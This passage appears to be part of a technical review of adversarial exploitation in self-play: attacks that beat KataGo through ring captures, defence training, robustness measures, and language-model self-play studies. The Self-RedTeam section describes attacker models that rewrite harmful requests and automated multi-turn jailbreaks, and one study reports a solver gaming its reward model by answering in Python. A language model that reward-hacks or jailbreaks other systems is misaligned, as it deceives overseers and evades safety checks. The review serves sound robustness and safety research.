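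*Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2022), the first version of the paper, reported win rates above 80% against KataGo with enough search to be nearly superhuman. Wang and colleagues later repeated the tests with settings closer to those of real matches and found that KataGo was no longer vulnerable with 32 visits. The exploit worked against KataGo with 8 visits, but its success depended on how well the exploiter predicted KataGo's replies. The weakness is therefore real but limited to low search. The evidence that a superhuman program can be exploited comes from their next exploiter.

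### Capturing a ring of stones

According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the patch was meant to keep new exploiters from getting stuck on the passing trick. Wang and colleagues trained a second exploiter against the patched KataGo, and it learned to win by exploiting a different weakness.

1. It places a small group of stones that looks doomed.
2. It lets KataGo surround that group, so that KataGo's stones link up into a closed ring.
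3. It slowly surrounds the ring from the outside.
4. It fills the ring's last liberties and captures the whole ring, which is usually enough to win the game.

KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late. In one analysed game, KataGo with 1,600 visits rated its chance of winning above 90% before the tenth move. The exploiter placed the bait at move 20 and began to surround the ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a person who had played Go for a few months might have found. In most games, its network estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before the capture.

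This attack also works when KataGo searches. The exploiter used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version of KataGo | Games | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | Original | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | Original | 50 | 72% |

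The results against the original show that the exploiter wasn't relying on a side effect of the patch. If the exploiter played each colour equally often, these win rates put KataGo's exploitability at 0.95 or more at 4,096 visits and 0.44 or more at ten million, where 1 means that a best response wins every game. The last two rows have a margin of error of about 12 points, so they show that the exploiter wins more often than not, but not whether it really does worse at ten million visits than at one million. Ten million visits takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

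Training the exploiter took about 2,223 GPU-days on Nvidia V100 graphics processors, which Wang and colleagues put at 14% of KataGo's training computation. A follow-up study by Tseng, McLean and colleagues, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), estimated KataGo's training computation more carefully and lowered the figure to 10%.

### Why more search is not enough

More search helps KataGo. A Go expert on the team collected ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had lost a winning advantage against an earlier version of the exploiter. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them.

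The final exploiter had trained against KataGo with up to 131,072 visits, and it had learned to set deeper traps. In 25 of its wins against KataGo with ten million visits, KataGo made its decisive mistake an average of 8.4 moves before the capture. The average was 6.4 moves in 25 of the earlier exploiter's wins against much less search. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits to find a winning move in five positions from games it had lost to the final exploiter with a million visits, and it chose a losing move every time.

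The exploiter was slow to learn to beat search, so a tester who stopped early could have wrongly concluded that more training of the same kind wouldn't help. After 220 million of its 545 million training steps, it was consistently beating KataGo without search by surrounding large groups that often weren't rings, but it won almost no games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. It didn't start winning consistently against strong search until nearly 500 million steps. The delay was shorter as a share of computation, because training games took much more computation once KataGo searched more. The exploiter was winning most of its games at 4,096 visits after about a third of its total computation. Tseng and colleagues note that it made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

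### The exploiter loses to amateurs

Wang and colleagues tested their exploiters against weak human players to check whether they beat KataGo simply by being better at Go. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the ring exploiter by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White, and beat the passing exploiter easily. The ring exploiter also played more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS, an online Go server, and finished with a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice level.

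KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, and novices beat the exploiter, yet the exploiter beats KataGo. Giving each player a single rating could not describe this cycle. The cycle also limits what one can infer from Czarnecki and colleagues' claim that cycles shrink as skill rises, because it includes one of the strongest programs in the world.

Other results suggest the exploiter isn't winning through general skill. It did no better, and may have done worse, when it searched more than 600 positions per move. It won less often against a very early, weak KataGo network than against the strongest one. Wang and colleagues think the weak network often makes unnecessary defensive moves that happen to save its stones.

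The control has one flaw: the exploiter was badly prepared for its human opponents because its search predicted their moves as if they were KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much, because the exploiter's skill doesn't carry over well even between different KataGo networks.

### Other programs and human attackers

Without further training, the ring exploiter won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. It still searched as if its opponent were KataGo, so it failed to predict many of their moves.

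The exploiter loses to weak amateurs, so these win rates, though low, are much higher than an ordinary player of its strength could achieve. In the comments on a 2023 LessWrong post, *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, one of the researchers calculated that a person who won 3.5% of games against the world's top player would rank in about the top 250.

One commenter on that post had argued that the attack showed a problem with one program, not with Go programs in general, but withdrew the objection after reading this reply. Wu added that he had tried several test positions by hand on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and that all three misjudged rings as badly as KataGo did. He suspects the win rates are low mostly because the exploiter wasn't trained against those programs.

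Timbers and colleagues had already beaten another Go program, a copy of AlphaZero, in 90% of games when it played without search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits. It is unclear whether their exploiter used the same weakness, or how strong the program was. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength in three ways, with results ranging from the human top 300 to slightly superhuman.

People can use the exploit too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the exploiter's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, an independent version of KataGo and the strongest program available on KGS at the time. He also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would make a professional almost certain to win against anyone. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero too when they used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since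 used the method against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

Pelrine's wins also answer an objection about fairness. A commenter on the LessWrong post compared the exploiter to someone who prepares for the chess champion Magnus Carlsen by querying a perfect simulation of him millions of times. The exploiter had that kind of access to KataGo, but Pelrine needed only game records, and the program he beat most often was different from the one the exploiter had trained against.

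### Why rings fool the network

Wu thinks that KataGo miscounts the liberties of a group that forms a ring. KataGo's network is convolutional, which means that each layer combines information only from neighbouring points. It could count a long group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. This works if the group is a line or has branches, because each liberty is counted once. In a ring, a total can travel all the way round to its starting point and add the same liberties again, so a ring with few liberties would look safe.

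Wu's main evidence is that the error disappears when he edits a position to break the ring, even if he keeps everything else that matters tactically. He estimates that large rings not already safe for other reasons arise naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, so training would do little to teach a network the more complicated method needed to count them correctly. He was more than 70% confident in this general explanation.

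Wang and colleagues found partial support for Wu's explanation inside the network. They compared nearly identical positions, only one of which contained a ring, and found that a few channels in layer 26 responded very differently. Retraining KataGo on ring positions changed the same channels. These results suggest where the error appears in the network, but they do not show whether the network counts liberties the way Wu describes.

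### Training KataGo on the exploit

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions, most of which he had picked by hand from the exploiter's games. By May 2023, the original exploiter's win rate had fallen to zero in 50 games against a new KataGo network using only 32 visits, and to 5.9% in 2,000 games against the same network without search.

Wang and colleagues then continued training the exploiter against the retrained networks for another 1,155 GPU-days. The exploiter won 188 of 400 games (47%) against the May 2023 network with 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 with 100,000 visits. It still captured rings, but in a different part of the board. It also became more specialised, and its win rate against the 2022 network fell from 97% to 56%.

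Tseng and colleagues, whose team includes several of the same researchers, continued these tests with newer KataGo networks. For each test, they trained a new exploiter using Wang and colleagues' method. The table shows how the results depend on whether KataGo had already trained on positions from that exploiter.

| KataGo network | Exploiter | Trained on its positions? | KataGo's visits | Exploiter's win rate |
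|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Original ring exploiter | No | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Original ring exploiter | Yes | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023 | Retrained ring exploiter | No | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | New ring exploiter | No | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | The same one | Yes | 4,096 | 3% |
| December 2023 | Gift exploiter | No | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Gift exploiter | Yes | 512 | 0% |
| May 2024 | "Big" ring exploiter | No | 4,096 | 75% |

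Every exploiter did well until KataGo trained on its positions, and then it won almost no games. An opponent that has contributed to a policy's training is no longer held out, so its falling win rate is weak evidence of how the policy will do against anyone else. The 0% and 3% in the table were accurate, but a developer who relied on them would have wrongly concluded that KataGo was safe. The "big" exploiter, named for the large rings it captures, took only 293 more GPU-days to train from the 2023 version, and it won 56% of games even when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

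Further training has removed particular versions of the weakness, and an attacker now needs more computation, but new versions of the attack have continued to work. Some commentators had expected further training to remove the weakness soon.

The *gift exploiter* uses a weakness unrelated to rings. It sets up positions where KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position blocks the recapture, so a group of the exploiter's stones that had seemed dead survives. KataGo's developer reports, in the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same when the repetition rule changes. The shape is common in ordinary games and almost always harmless there. The mistake lies only two or three moves ahead, so moderate search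 usually finds it, and the exploiter's win rate fell sharply above 1,024 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer used hand-picked positions in only a tiny share of training games. Tseng and colleagues tested whether a larger effort would work better. For nine rounds, they alternated between training KataGo against the latest exploiter and training the exploiter against the latest KataGo. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen exploiter and the rest against itself to maintain its general skill.

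After each round, KataGo won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the exploiter it had just faced, and the final version also beat all the earlier exploiters. But one more exploiter, trained by continuing from the previous ones, beat the final version in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

Tseng and colleagues also trained an exploiter without using any of the earlier rounds. They started from an early checkpoint of the original exploiter, which did not yet capture rings reliably. After training with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended KataGo, the new exploiter won 81% of games against it at 512 visits. It still captured rings, but did so by leaving many of its own stones around them open to capture.

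That exploiter won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, and a third won 5%. The exploiter that won 42% at 65,536 visits shows that the defended program was exploitable even when it searched deeply, but testers with only the other two might have reported that it was safe. Tseng and colleagues do not know why some exploiters work well against deep search and others don't. They suspect that it depends on where training starts and how the opponents get harder.

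The whole procedure used 282 GPU-days for defence and 5,114 for attack, so finding new weaknesses took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. All nine rounds produced ring attacks so similar that a person who knew how to beat one would almost certainly know how to beat them all, but KataGo did not learn a rule that covered every version. The training also made KataGo slightly weaker at ordinary Go, by about 107 Elo points at 4,096 visits.

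KataGo's developer offers an explanation in the comments on *Beyond the Board*. An enormous number of different fights can involve a ring, because rings can be large or small, enclose live or dead stones, and have many or few liberties. Self-play explores the fights of ordinary Go thoroughly but rarely produces rings, and what the network learns from ordinary fights does not seem to carry over to them. Once an exploiter finds a weakness that works, its training does not reward it for finding others, so each exploiter probably reveals one or two weaknesses out of many.

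### Replacing the convolutional network

If the vulnerability came from the way convolutional networks pass information between neighbouring points, a different kind of network might avoid it. A *vision transformer* divides the board into small patches and can compare any patch with any other in a single layer. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with this design entirely through self-play. They estimate that it plays as well as the best humans with 32,768 visits and better than them with 65,536. It won two of three games against professional players.

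Without further training, the original ring exploiter won 2.5% of games against the transformer program at 512 visits. After 409 more GPU-days of training, fewer than the 563 used to train the transformer program, the exploiter won 78% at 65,536 visits. In one position on an 11-by-11 board, Black was winning, but the program gave White an 80% chance of winning. When the researchers moved one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 2%.

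These results rule out convolution as the only cause of the vulnerability, although Tseng and colleagues accept that a much deeper transformer might do better. They cite another team's hybrid of a convolutional network and a transformer, which was more robust to a set of ring positions but still vulnerable.

The transformer program's vulnerability appeared early in training and showed no sign of fading. A convolutional program trained the same way also became more vulnerable to the original exploiter as it grew stronger. Self-play therefore improved both programs against ordinary opponents while making them easier for this exploiter to beat.

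### Three definitions of robustness

Exploitability is as crude a measure in Go as in chess. Tseng and colleagues propose three other ways to describe how robust a Go program is.

A program is *human-robust* if there is no point in a game where a person of ordinary skill, taking over without the benefit of hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do substantially better. None of the tested programs meets this standard. An amateur can defend against the ring attacks almost every time by capturing the small group inside the ring, and can defeat the gift attack by not giving up the two stones.

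A program's *training-compute robustness* at level p is the least computation needed to train an opponent that beats it in at least a fraction 1 − p of games while using no more computation per move than the program does. At the 50% level, this can't exceed the computation used to train the program, because repeating the same training would produce an equally strong opponent. A successful exploiter gives only an upper limit, since another might take less computation to train. The "big" exploiter beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits after training with 9% as much computation as the network, so the network's robustness at the 50% level is at most 9% of its training computation.

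By this measure, KataGo's retraining helped. The original exploiter reached a 65% win rate against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits after about 750 GPU-days. The exploiter that reached 65% against the December 2023 network had used 4,476 GPU-days, about six times as many, including the training of the earlier exploiters it started from. The real increase may be smaller, because the "big" exploiter used only 3,671 GPU-days and did better against the same network at 65,536 visits, winning 35% of games compared with 27%.

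*Inference-compute robustness* measures how quickly a program's win rate against an exploiter rises as it searches more, compared with how quickly its results improve against a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. KataGo's results improved more slowly against the strongest ring exploiters than against the copy, so it needs more search to beat them than to beat itself. Its results against the gift exploiter improved quickly, so the gift attack is a failure of human robustness that extra search largely corrects.

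### Is self-play the cause?

Similar weaknesses appeared in programs with different networks, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is a likely cause. A program that always plays an equally strong opponent that reasons the same way gains little from exploring unusual positions. It may learn a method of judging groups that works in nearly all its training games but fails badly on rings. KataGo's developer similarly thinks rings are too rare in self-play for the network to learn them well.

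The experiments do not establish that self-play causes the weakness. All the tested programs used both self-play and deep neural networks, and Tseng and colleagues say that the weakness could come from deep learning more generally. A better test would train an equally strong program against a varied population of opponents, then attack it with fresh exploiters on a similar budget. Tseng and colleagues recommend trying PSRO, or the method behind DeepNash, which approximates a Nash equilibrium and has mastered the hidden-information board game Stratego. The nine rounds of attack and defence also added exploiters to training, but all of these exploiters used some form of the ring attack, so KataGo did not meet a wide variety of opponents.

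The May 2024 network is the newest that Tseng and colleagues tested. KataGo's developers began releasing larger and stronger networks that month, but the researchers did not test these because doing so would have required changes to their own software. The older exploiters would be a poor test of the new networks, because KataGo has already trained on positions from several of those exploiters.

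## Language models trained by self-play

Two differences from Go programs limit what a tester can measure about a language model. A language model's move may be a paragraph of free text instead of a choice from a list of legal moves, and its success may be judged by another model instead of being settled by the rules.

A best response to a policy that writes free text exists in principle, because messages have a maximum length, but nobody can calculate one. If a model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of 100,000, it can write about 10⁵⁰⁰ different messages of 100 tokens. By comparison, Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal board positions. Testers have to search for good replies or train an opponent, and both methods give only a lower bound on exploitability.

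When the judge is itself a model, a policy can learn to exploit the flaws of the judge it trained with. If the same judge scores the test, the policy's results will look too good even against new opponents. The test should therefore use a held-out judge as well, one that played no part in training the policy.

### Writing down an equilibrium

Some language games avoid both problems because they are tiny and have fixed payoffs. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, gave models payoff tables for two-player zero-sum games. They drew the payoffs at random, so a model could not simply recall a textbook answer. The model had to write down a probability for each row and each column. With payoff table A, row probabilities p and column probabilities q, the NashConv is

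max over rows i of (Aq)ᵢ − min over columns j of (pA)ⱼ

The first term is the most a row player could earn against q, and the second is the least a column player could hold p to. Exploitability is half the difference between them, and an answer succeeds if its exploitability is below a tenth of the gap between the largest and smallest payoffs. Playing rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20% would fail, because its exploitability is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.2, a tenth of the payoff gap of 2.

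Qwen3.5-9B, the model in most of the experiments, did well on famous games but poorly on random ones. Nie and colleagues then trained copies of it on only 2×2 and 3×3 games. They trained some copies on a solver's answers and rewarded others for low exploitability without showing them any solutions. The table gives success rates averaged over three training runs per method.

| Game size | Untrained, best of four answers | Solver's answers, best of four | Solver's answers, first answer | Exploitability reward, best of four | Exploitability reward, first answer |
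|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 34% | 100% | 100% | 85% | 77% |
| 3×3 | 18% | 97% | 84% | 66% | 50% |
| 5×5 | 2% | 61% | 33% | 37% | 21% |
| 7×7 | 0% | 32% | 12% | 18% | 7% |

The gains on 5×5 and 7×7 games are evidence that the models learned something about computing equilibria, since they had never trained on games that large. But the best-of-four figures make the models look less exploitable than they are, because the testers drew four answers to each game and kept the least exploitable one. A user could do the same only by calculating exploitability too. Keeping the strongest of several exploiters, by contrast, is a sound way to test a policy.

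Both methods also had a limited ability to generalise, and nearly always failed on random 12×12 games. But when the 12×12 game was a 3×3 game with added rows and columns that no sensible player would choose, the model trained on the solver's answers succeeded 95% of the time. It had learned to discard bad options, but not to solve a game with many good ones.

A threshold on exploitability can also be too easy to meet. Choosing every option with equal probability met the threshold in only 4% of the 7×7 games, but in all 30 of the 20×20 games with normally distributed payoffs, because this strategy is close to optimal in large random games of that kind.

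Neither training method was self-play. Nie and colleagues avoided one form of it after proving that the model learns nothing from it. In that form, training scores each written answer twice, once as the row player with reward r and once as the column player with reward −r, and compares all the scores in a single group. The average is exactly zero, so the two updates to each answer cancel. This problem does not affect self-play in which each side writes its own moves.

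### Choosing a mixture and playing it

A model that can write down an equilibrium may still be unable to play it. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested this with a game in which Row wants to match Column's choice and Column wants to choose differently. Each cell of the payoff matrix gives Row's prize, then Column's, as multiples of a base amount.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
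|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Each player's equilibrium mixture makes the other player indifferent between their two options. Column's prizes do not depend on k, so Row should play Top half the time however large k is. Column should play Left with probability 1/k. The total prize is constant only when k is 2, so the other versions are not zero-sum, and Foster measures the opponent's gain over its equilibrium payoff.

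Six models played the game, three with open weights and three commercial. When they reasoned before answering and k was 8, each chose Top in at least 95% of its replies as Row. An opponent who always plays Right earns 2 against a player who always plays Top, one third more than the equilibrium payoff of 1.5. In many replies, the models worked out the equilibrium correctly but still settled on one action. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, and continued, "But since I have to pick one".

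Overall action frequencies can hide predictable play. In all 1,440 of its replies as Row when k was 2, Gemma 4 chose whichever action the prompt listed first. An opponent who could see the prompt would have known every move in advance, yet Gemma 4's overall share of Top was 50%, because Foster listed each action first half the time.

Foster also gave the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. When a prompt stated the probabilities to use, all six models used the tool and matched those probabilities closely. But during the game, some models often didn't use it. Gemma 4 used it in only 7% of its decisions when k was 4 or 8.

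To measure exploitability, Foster fitted an opponent to each model's replies. For each exact wording of the prompt, the opponent picked the action with the highest payoff against 10 replies from a commercial model or 40 from an open one. Scoring the opponent on the same replies would overstate its payoff, because some of the pattern it had found would be luck. For example, if a model chooses between two actions with equal probability, the more common action appears 6.2 times in ten replies on average, so an opponent would seem to guess right 62% of the time. If the payoff is 2 for a right guess and 1 for a wrong one, that looks like an 8% gain over the equilibrium payoff, even though the model has no weakness to exploit. With 40 replies, the false gain is still about 4%.

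Foster therefore splits the replies at random into two halves, using one to pick the opponent's action and the other to calculate that action's average payoff. An action that looked good only by luck in the first half has no advantage in the second. The result is a lower bound on the best response's gain. The table gives the gains as percentages of the opponent's equilibrium payoff, with 95% confidence intervals.

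| Model | Gain without the random-number tool | Gain with it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5% | 3.9% (2.1 to 5.8) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1% | 11.1% (8.9 to 13.3) |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2% | 13.7% (10.1 to 17.3) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8% | −1.5% (−7.3 to 4.3) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6% | 3.7% (−1.9 to 9.3) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9% | 6.6% (4.0 to 9.2) |

The tool reduced every model's losses, but four of the six remained clearly exploitable. The sample was small enough that an opponent who knew Claude Haiku's exact probabilities might still gain up to 14%, so the result does not show that the model was safe.

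The fitted opponent also uses only the frequency of each action, so it misses patterns in their order. In a separate task, Foster told the models to mix evenly and showed them their own earlier choices. Five of the six then switched actions in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. They chose each action about half the time, but an opponent who remembered the last choice could usually have predicted the next.

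Foster tested the models as released, so the results do not show the effect of self-play. The same split-sample test would work on a model trained by self-play in any game with few enough actions.

### One model on both sides of three games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. One network played both seats, with its role given in the instructions. A program enforced the rules and decided the winner, so the network could not earn reward by fooling a judge. *SPIRAL* subtracted each seat's average result from that seat's reward, so that a first-move advantage would not count as skill.

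The aim was to improve general reasoning. Self-play raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the average only to 39.7%. Self-play also helped the other models, adding ten points for Qwen3-8B-Base but only two for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

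Liu and colleagues also trained models against fixed opponents. Training against a random player gave no improvement. Training against either of two existing language models helped at first, but then progress stopped and the final gains were smaller than with self-play. Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with win rates during training.

| Training step | Self-play model against its version from 16 steps earlier | Fixed-opponent model against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite |
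|---|---|---|
| 16 | 52.3% | 0.0% |
| 128 | 51.7% | 37.5% |
| 384 | 50.9% | 62.5% |

They interpret the win rates against Gemini in the second column as exploitation of one opponent instead of continued learning. The win rates can't establish that, because a model that was improving in general would also beat Gemini more often. The self-play column is just as uninformative, since those win rates stay near 50% whether or not the model improves. The benchmark scores are better evidence for self-play.

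*Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* supports the same conclusion with outside opponents. Its training method, SCO-PAL, was used to train one version of the model by self-play and others against a random player or tree search at one of six strengths. Each version was tested on six games, including Kuhn poker and liar's dice, against a random player, a strong tree search, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The self-play version had the highest average win rate, even though another version had trained against tree search of the same strength as the test opponent. It won 54.76% against GPT-4, counting draws as half a win. None of the four test opponents had been trained to beat the self-play version.

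### New games, and the choice of opponent

Liu and colleagues also tested their models on three games not used in training. Across the three training games and the three new ones, the model trained on all three training games had an average win rate of 59.5% against Gemini-2.0-Flash, compared with 18.7% for the untrained model. That gap probably overstates the gain in strategic skill, because the untrained model won less often than a player choosing random moves in both tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, which suggests that it often failed to give a valid move. An ordinary instruction-tuned model averaged 57.6%.

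The researchers also trained a specialist on each of the three games and played the specialists against one another. In Pig Dice, one of the new games, results depended heavily on the opponent. The negotiation specialist won 98.6% of its games against Gemini-2.0-Flash but 1.1% against the other two specialists. Every trained or instruction-tuned model in the comparison beat Gemini at least 97% of the time, so a win over Gemini did not indicate how strong a player was. Matches between specialists trained on different games are a form of cross-play, but they do not measure how much results vary between runs of the same method.

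None of these results measures exploitability. A mathematics benchmark has no opponent, so a higher score is evidence that skills carry over to other tasks, but not that the model is harder to beat. Better reasoning can make a player more predictable. When Foster turned on reasoning for Qwen3.8, the model's average error in following stated probabilities rose from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points.

The missing measurement would be easy to make for Kuhn poker. A single hand has only 12 information states, so sampling 500 replies in each would take 6,000 queries and give a good estimate of the model's probabilities. Computing an exact best response to those estimates takes almost no computation, and the tester can score it on fresh replies, as Foster did. The version in SPIRAL lasts several rounds, and the model can react to earlier ones, so a full test would also have to cover different histories.

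GameSmith, which Li and colleagues built on SPIRAL with many more games, provides similar evidence. Training Qwen3-4B-Base on games that a larger model had played against itself raised its average score on 13 reasoning benchmarks from 45.5% to 62.5%. Its own self-play then raised the score to 64.9%, so most of the improvement came from the larger model's games. Li and colleagues also measured win rates on game variants that the model had not trained on. This tests whether its skill carries over to new rules, but not whether it holds up against an opponent looking for its weaknesses.

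### When a model decides who won

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) turns ordinary question answering into a game in which one model plays two roles. As the challenger it writes a question, and as the solver it answers several times. A separate *reward model*, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scores the answers. Training rewards the solver for high scores and the challenger for low ones.

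In some runs, the solver learned to answer most questions in Python code, which didn't help but earned high scores from the reward model. Neither a self-play win rate nor a match against another policy scored by the same reward model would have revealed the problem. To prevent this behavior, Kuba and colleagues gave both roles a second score for the quality of the question and answer. The game was then no longer zero-sum, so exploitability was no longer a simple measure of quality.

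The final test used a different judge, GPT-4o, to compare the trained models with the untrained one on a set of everyday instructions. The self-play model won 40.6% of the comparisons, and a model that learned from Alpaca, an existing collection of instructions, won 40.9%. Both did better than the untrained model would against itself, since ties count separately and it would win only a third of those comparisons. The held-out judge makes it less likely that the gain came from a quirk of the reward model. But the only opponent was the untrained model, so the test provides little evidence about performance against other opponents.

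In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the same model designs training tasks and tries to solve them. It writes each task as a program, including the code that checks whether an attempt succeeded. The designer's reward is the solver's score with a hint minus its score without one, so impossible tasks and easy tasks get no reward. Because the model writes its own success checks, high training scores could come from poor checks, which makes tests with outside scoring more important. On eight such benchmarks, SPADE's 30-billion-parameter model scored 5.3 points higher on average than the best method that trained on a fixed set of tasks. This is good evidence of transfer, but it doesn't show how the solver would do on tasks from a designer trained separately to defeat it.

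### Attack and defence in one model

Safety is one area where language models do face opponents who look for weaknesses, because some users try to get harmful answers from them. Self-RedTeam, the method of Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trains a single model to play both attacker and defender.

1. The attacker receives a request, which may be harmful or may be a harmless one that resembles a harmful request.
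2. It rewrites the request to make it harder to handle correctly, while keeping the original intent.
3. The defender, which is the same network with different instructions, answers the rewritten request.
4. A safety classifier labels the request as harmful or harmless, labels the answer in the same way, and notes whether the answer was a refusal.
5. The defender gains, and the attacker loses, when the answer is safe and when the defender refuses harmful requests or answers harmless ones. Training then updates the network in both roles.

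The harmless requests are needed because a model can avoid harmful answers by refusing every request, but it is then useless. One rival method that Liu and colleagues tested almost eliminated harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but it cut the share of harmless requests that the model answered from 92% to 0.4%.

They compared self-play with a defender trained only on fixed attacks. The fixed-attack defender soon handled its training attacks almost perfectly and did better in training than the self-play defender, but the self-play defender did better on most collections of adversarial requests from outside the training set. The table shows how often these requests got a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-14B. Training for both defenders also included ordinary conversation to preserve their general usefulness.

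| Test collection | Untrained | Trained on fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |

This is good evidence that training against a changing attacker helped, and that the training score alone would have favoured the wrong defender. The largest difference is on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the plain requests that the attacker rewrote in training, so it is a less independent test than the others. All four collections are fixed lists, so they cannot adapt to the defender.

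Liu and colleagues also used three automated attackers that do adapt. One plans a conversation over several turns, one repeatedly revises a single message in response to the defender's answers, and one searches for effective wording. None was used in training. The table shows their success rates before and after Self-RedTeam training.

| Model | Several turns | Repeated revision | Automated search |
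|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88% → 62% | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% → 80% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76% → 66% | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% |

Every rate fell, but the best attacker still succeeded against each model at least 62% of the time. The figures for multi-turn conversations are all even percentages, which would fit 50 test cases each. If so, chance could easily explain the drop from 76% to 66%, but not the drop from 88% to 62%. The table compares the self-play models only with untrained ones, so it shows that the whole training procedure made models harder for these attackers to beat, but not that self-play helped more than training on fixed attacks would have.

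### Testing with other judges

In Self-RedTeam, the classifier's labels are the reward, so the defender might have learned to get favorable labels without becoming safer. Liu and colleagues present three kinds of evidence against this.

They first replaced WildGuard, the training classifier, with another developer's Qwen3Guard and trained the 7B model again. If the earlier gains had depended on quirks of WildGuard, a model trained without it should have done worse on WildGuard's own tests, but it did slightly better. On WildGuardTest, the harmful-answer rate was 30.3% for the untrained model, 17.9% after training with WildGuard and 15.6% after training with Qwen3Guard. The three automated attackers had separate judges, a HarmBench classifier for two of them and GPT-4o for the third. The model also improved on several collections with their own labels for which requests it should refuse.

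Together these results make it unlikely that the gains came from fooling one judge. They would not reveal a mistake that all the judges share, such as missing the same unusual kind of harmful answer. To check for shared mistakes, people would need to read a sample of answers, particularly those that attackers obtained and every judge labelled safe.

### How far the safety theorem applies

Liu and colleagues also prove that if attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reward is at least zero for every possible prompt, which in their setting means that its answer is safe. They assume that refusing always earns exactly zero. At equilibrium, the defender must therefore earn at least zero on average, because otherwise it would do better by refusing everything. If some prompt led to a negative reward, the attacker could gain by sending that prompt every time, which would push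 the average below zero, so the two would not be at equilibrium.

The rewards used in training differ from those in the theorem. Let h be the reward for a safe answer and f the reward for refusing or answering appropriately. The defender's total reward from the contest is then as follows.

| Answer | Request labelled harmful | Request labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | h + f | h − f |
| Safe answer without a refusal | h − f | h + f |
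| Harmful answer without a refusal | −h − f | −h + f |

If h is larger than f, every safe answer in the table earns a positive reward and every harmful one a negative reward, so the same argument holds. If f is at least h, a harmful answer to a request labelled harmless earns a reward of at least zero, so such a reward no longer implies a safe answer. Training also includes terms that are not zero-sum, which reward both roles for using the right format, reward the attacker for keeping the original intent, and penalise the network for drifting too far from its starting point.

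Even with the theorem's own rewards, the guarantee for a model that samples its answers covers only the average reward for each prompt. A defender whose answers to some prompt earned 1 half the time and −1 the other half would satisfy the guarantee with an average of zero, although half of those answers would be harmful.

The larger gap is between the equilibrium and what training reaches. The theorem's attacker can send any prompt, while the attacker in training rewrote requests from a set of 26,000 and sent only one message per game. A defender could become unbeatable against that attacker and still fail against others. Both roles also share one set of weights, so neither can change without affecting the other, and such training is not guaranteed to converge. The repeated-revision attacker got harmful answers from the 14B model 10.8% of the time, so the trained model falls some way short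 of the fully safe model the theorem describes. Liu and colleagues accept that exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice and present the theorem as motivation for the method.

### The missing exploiters

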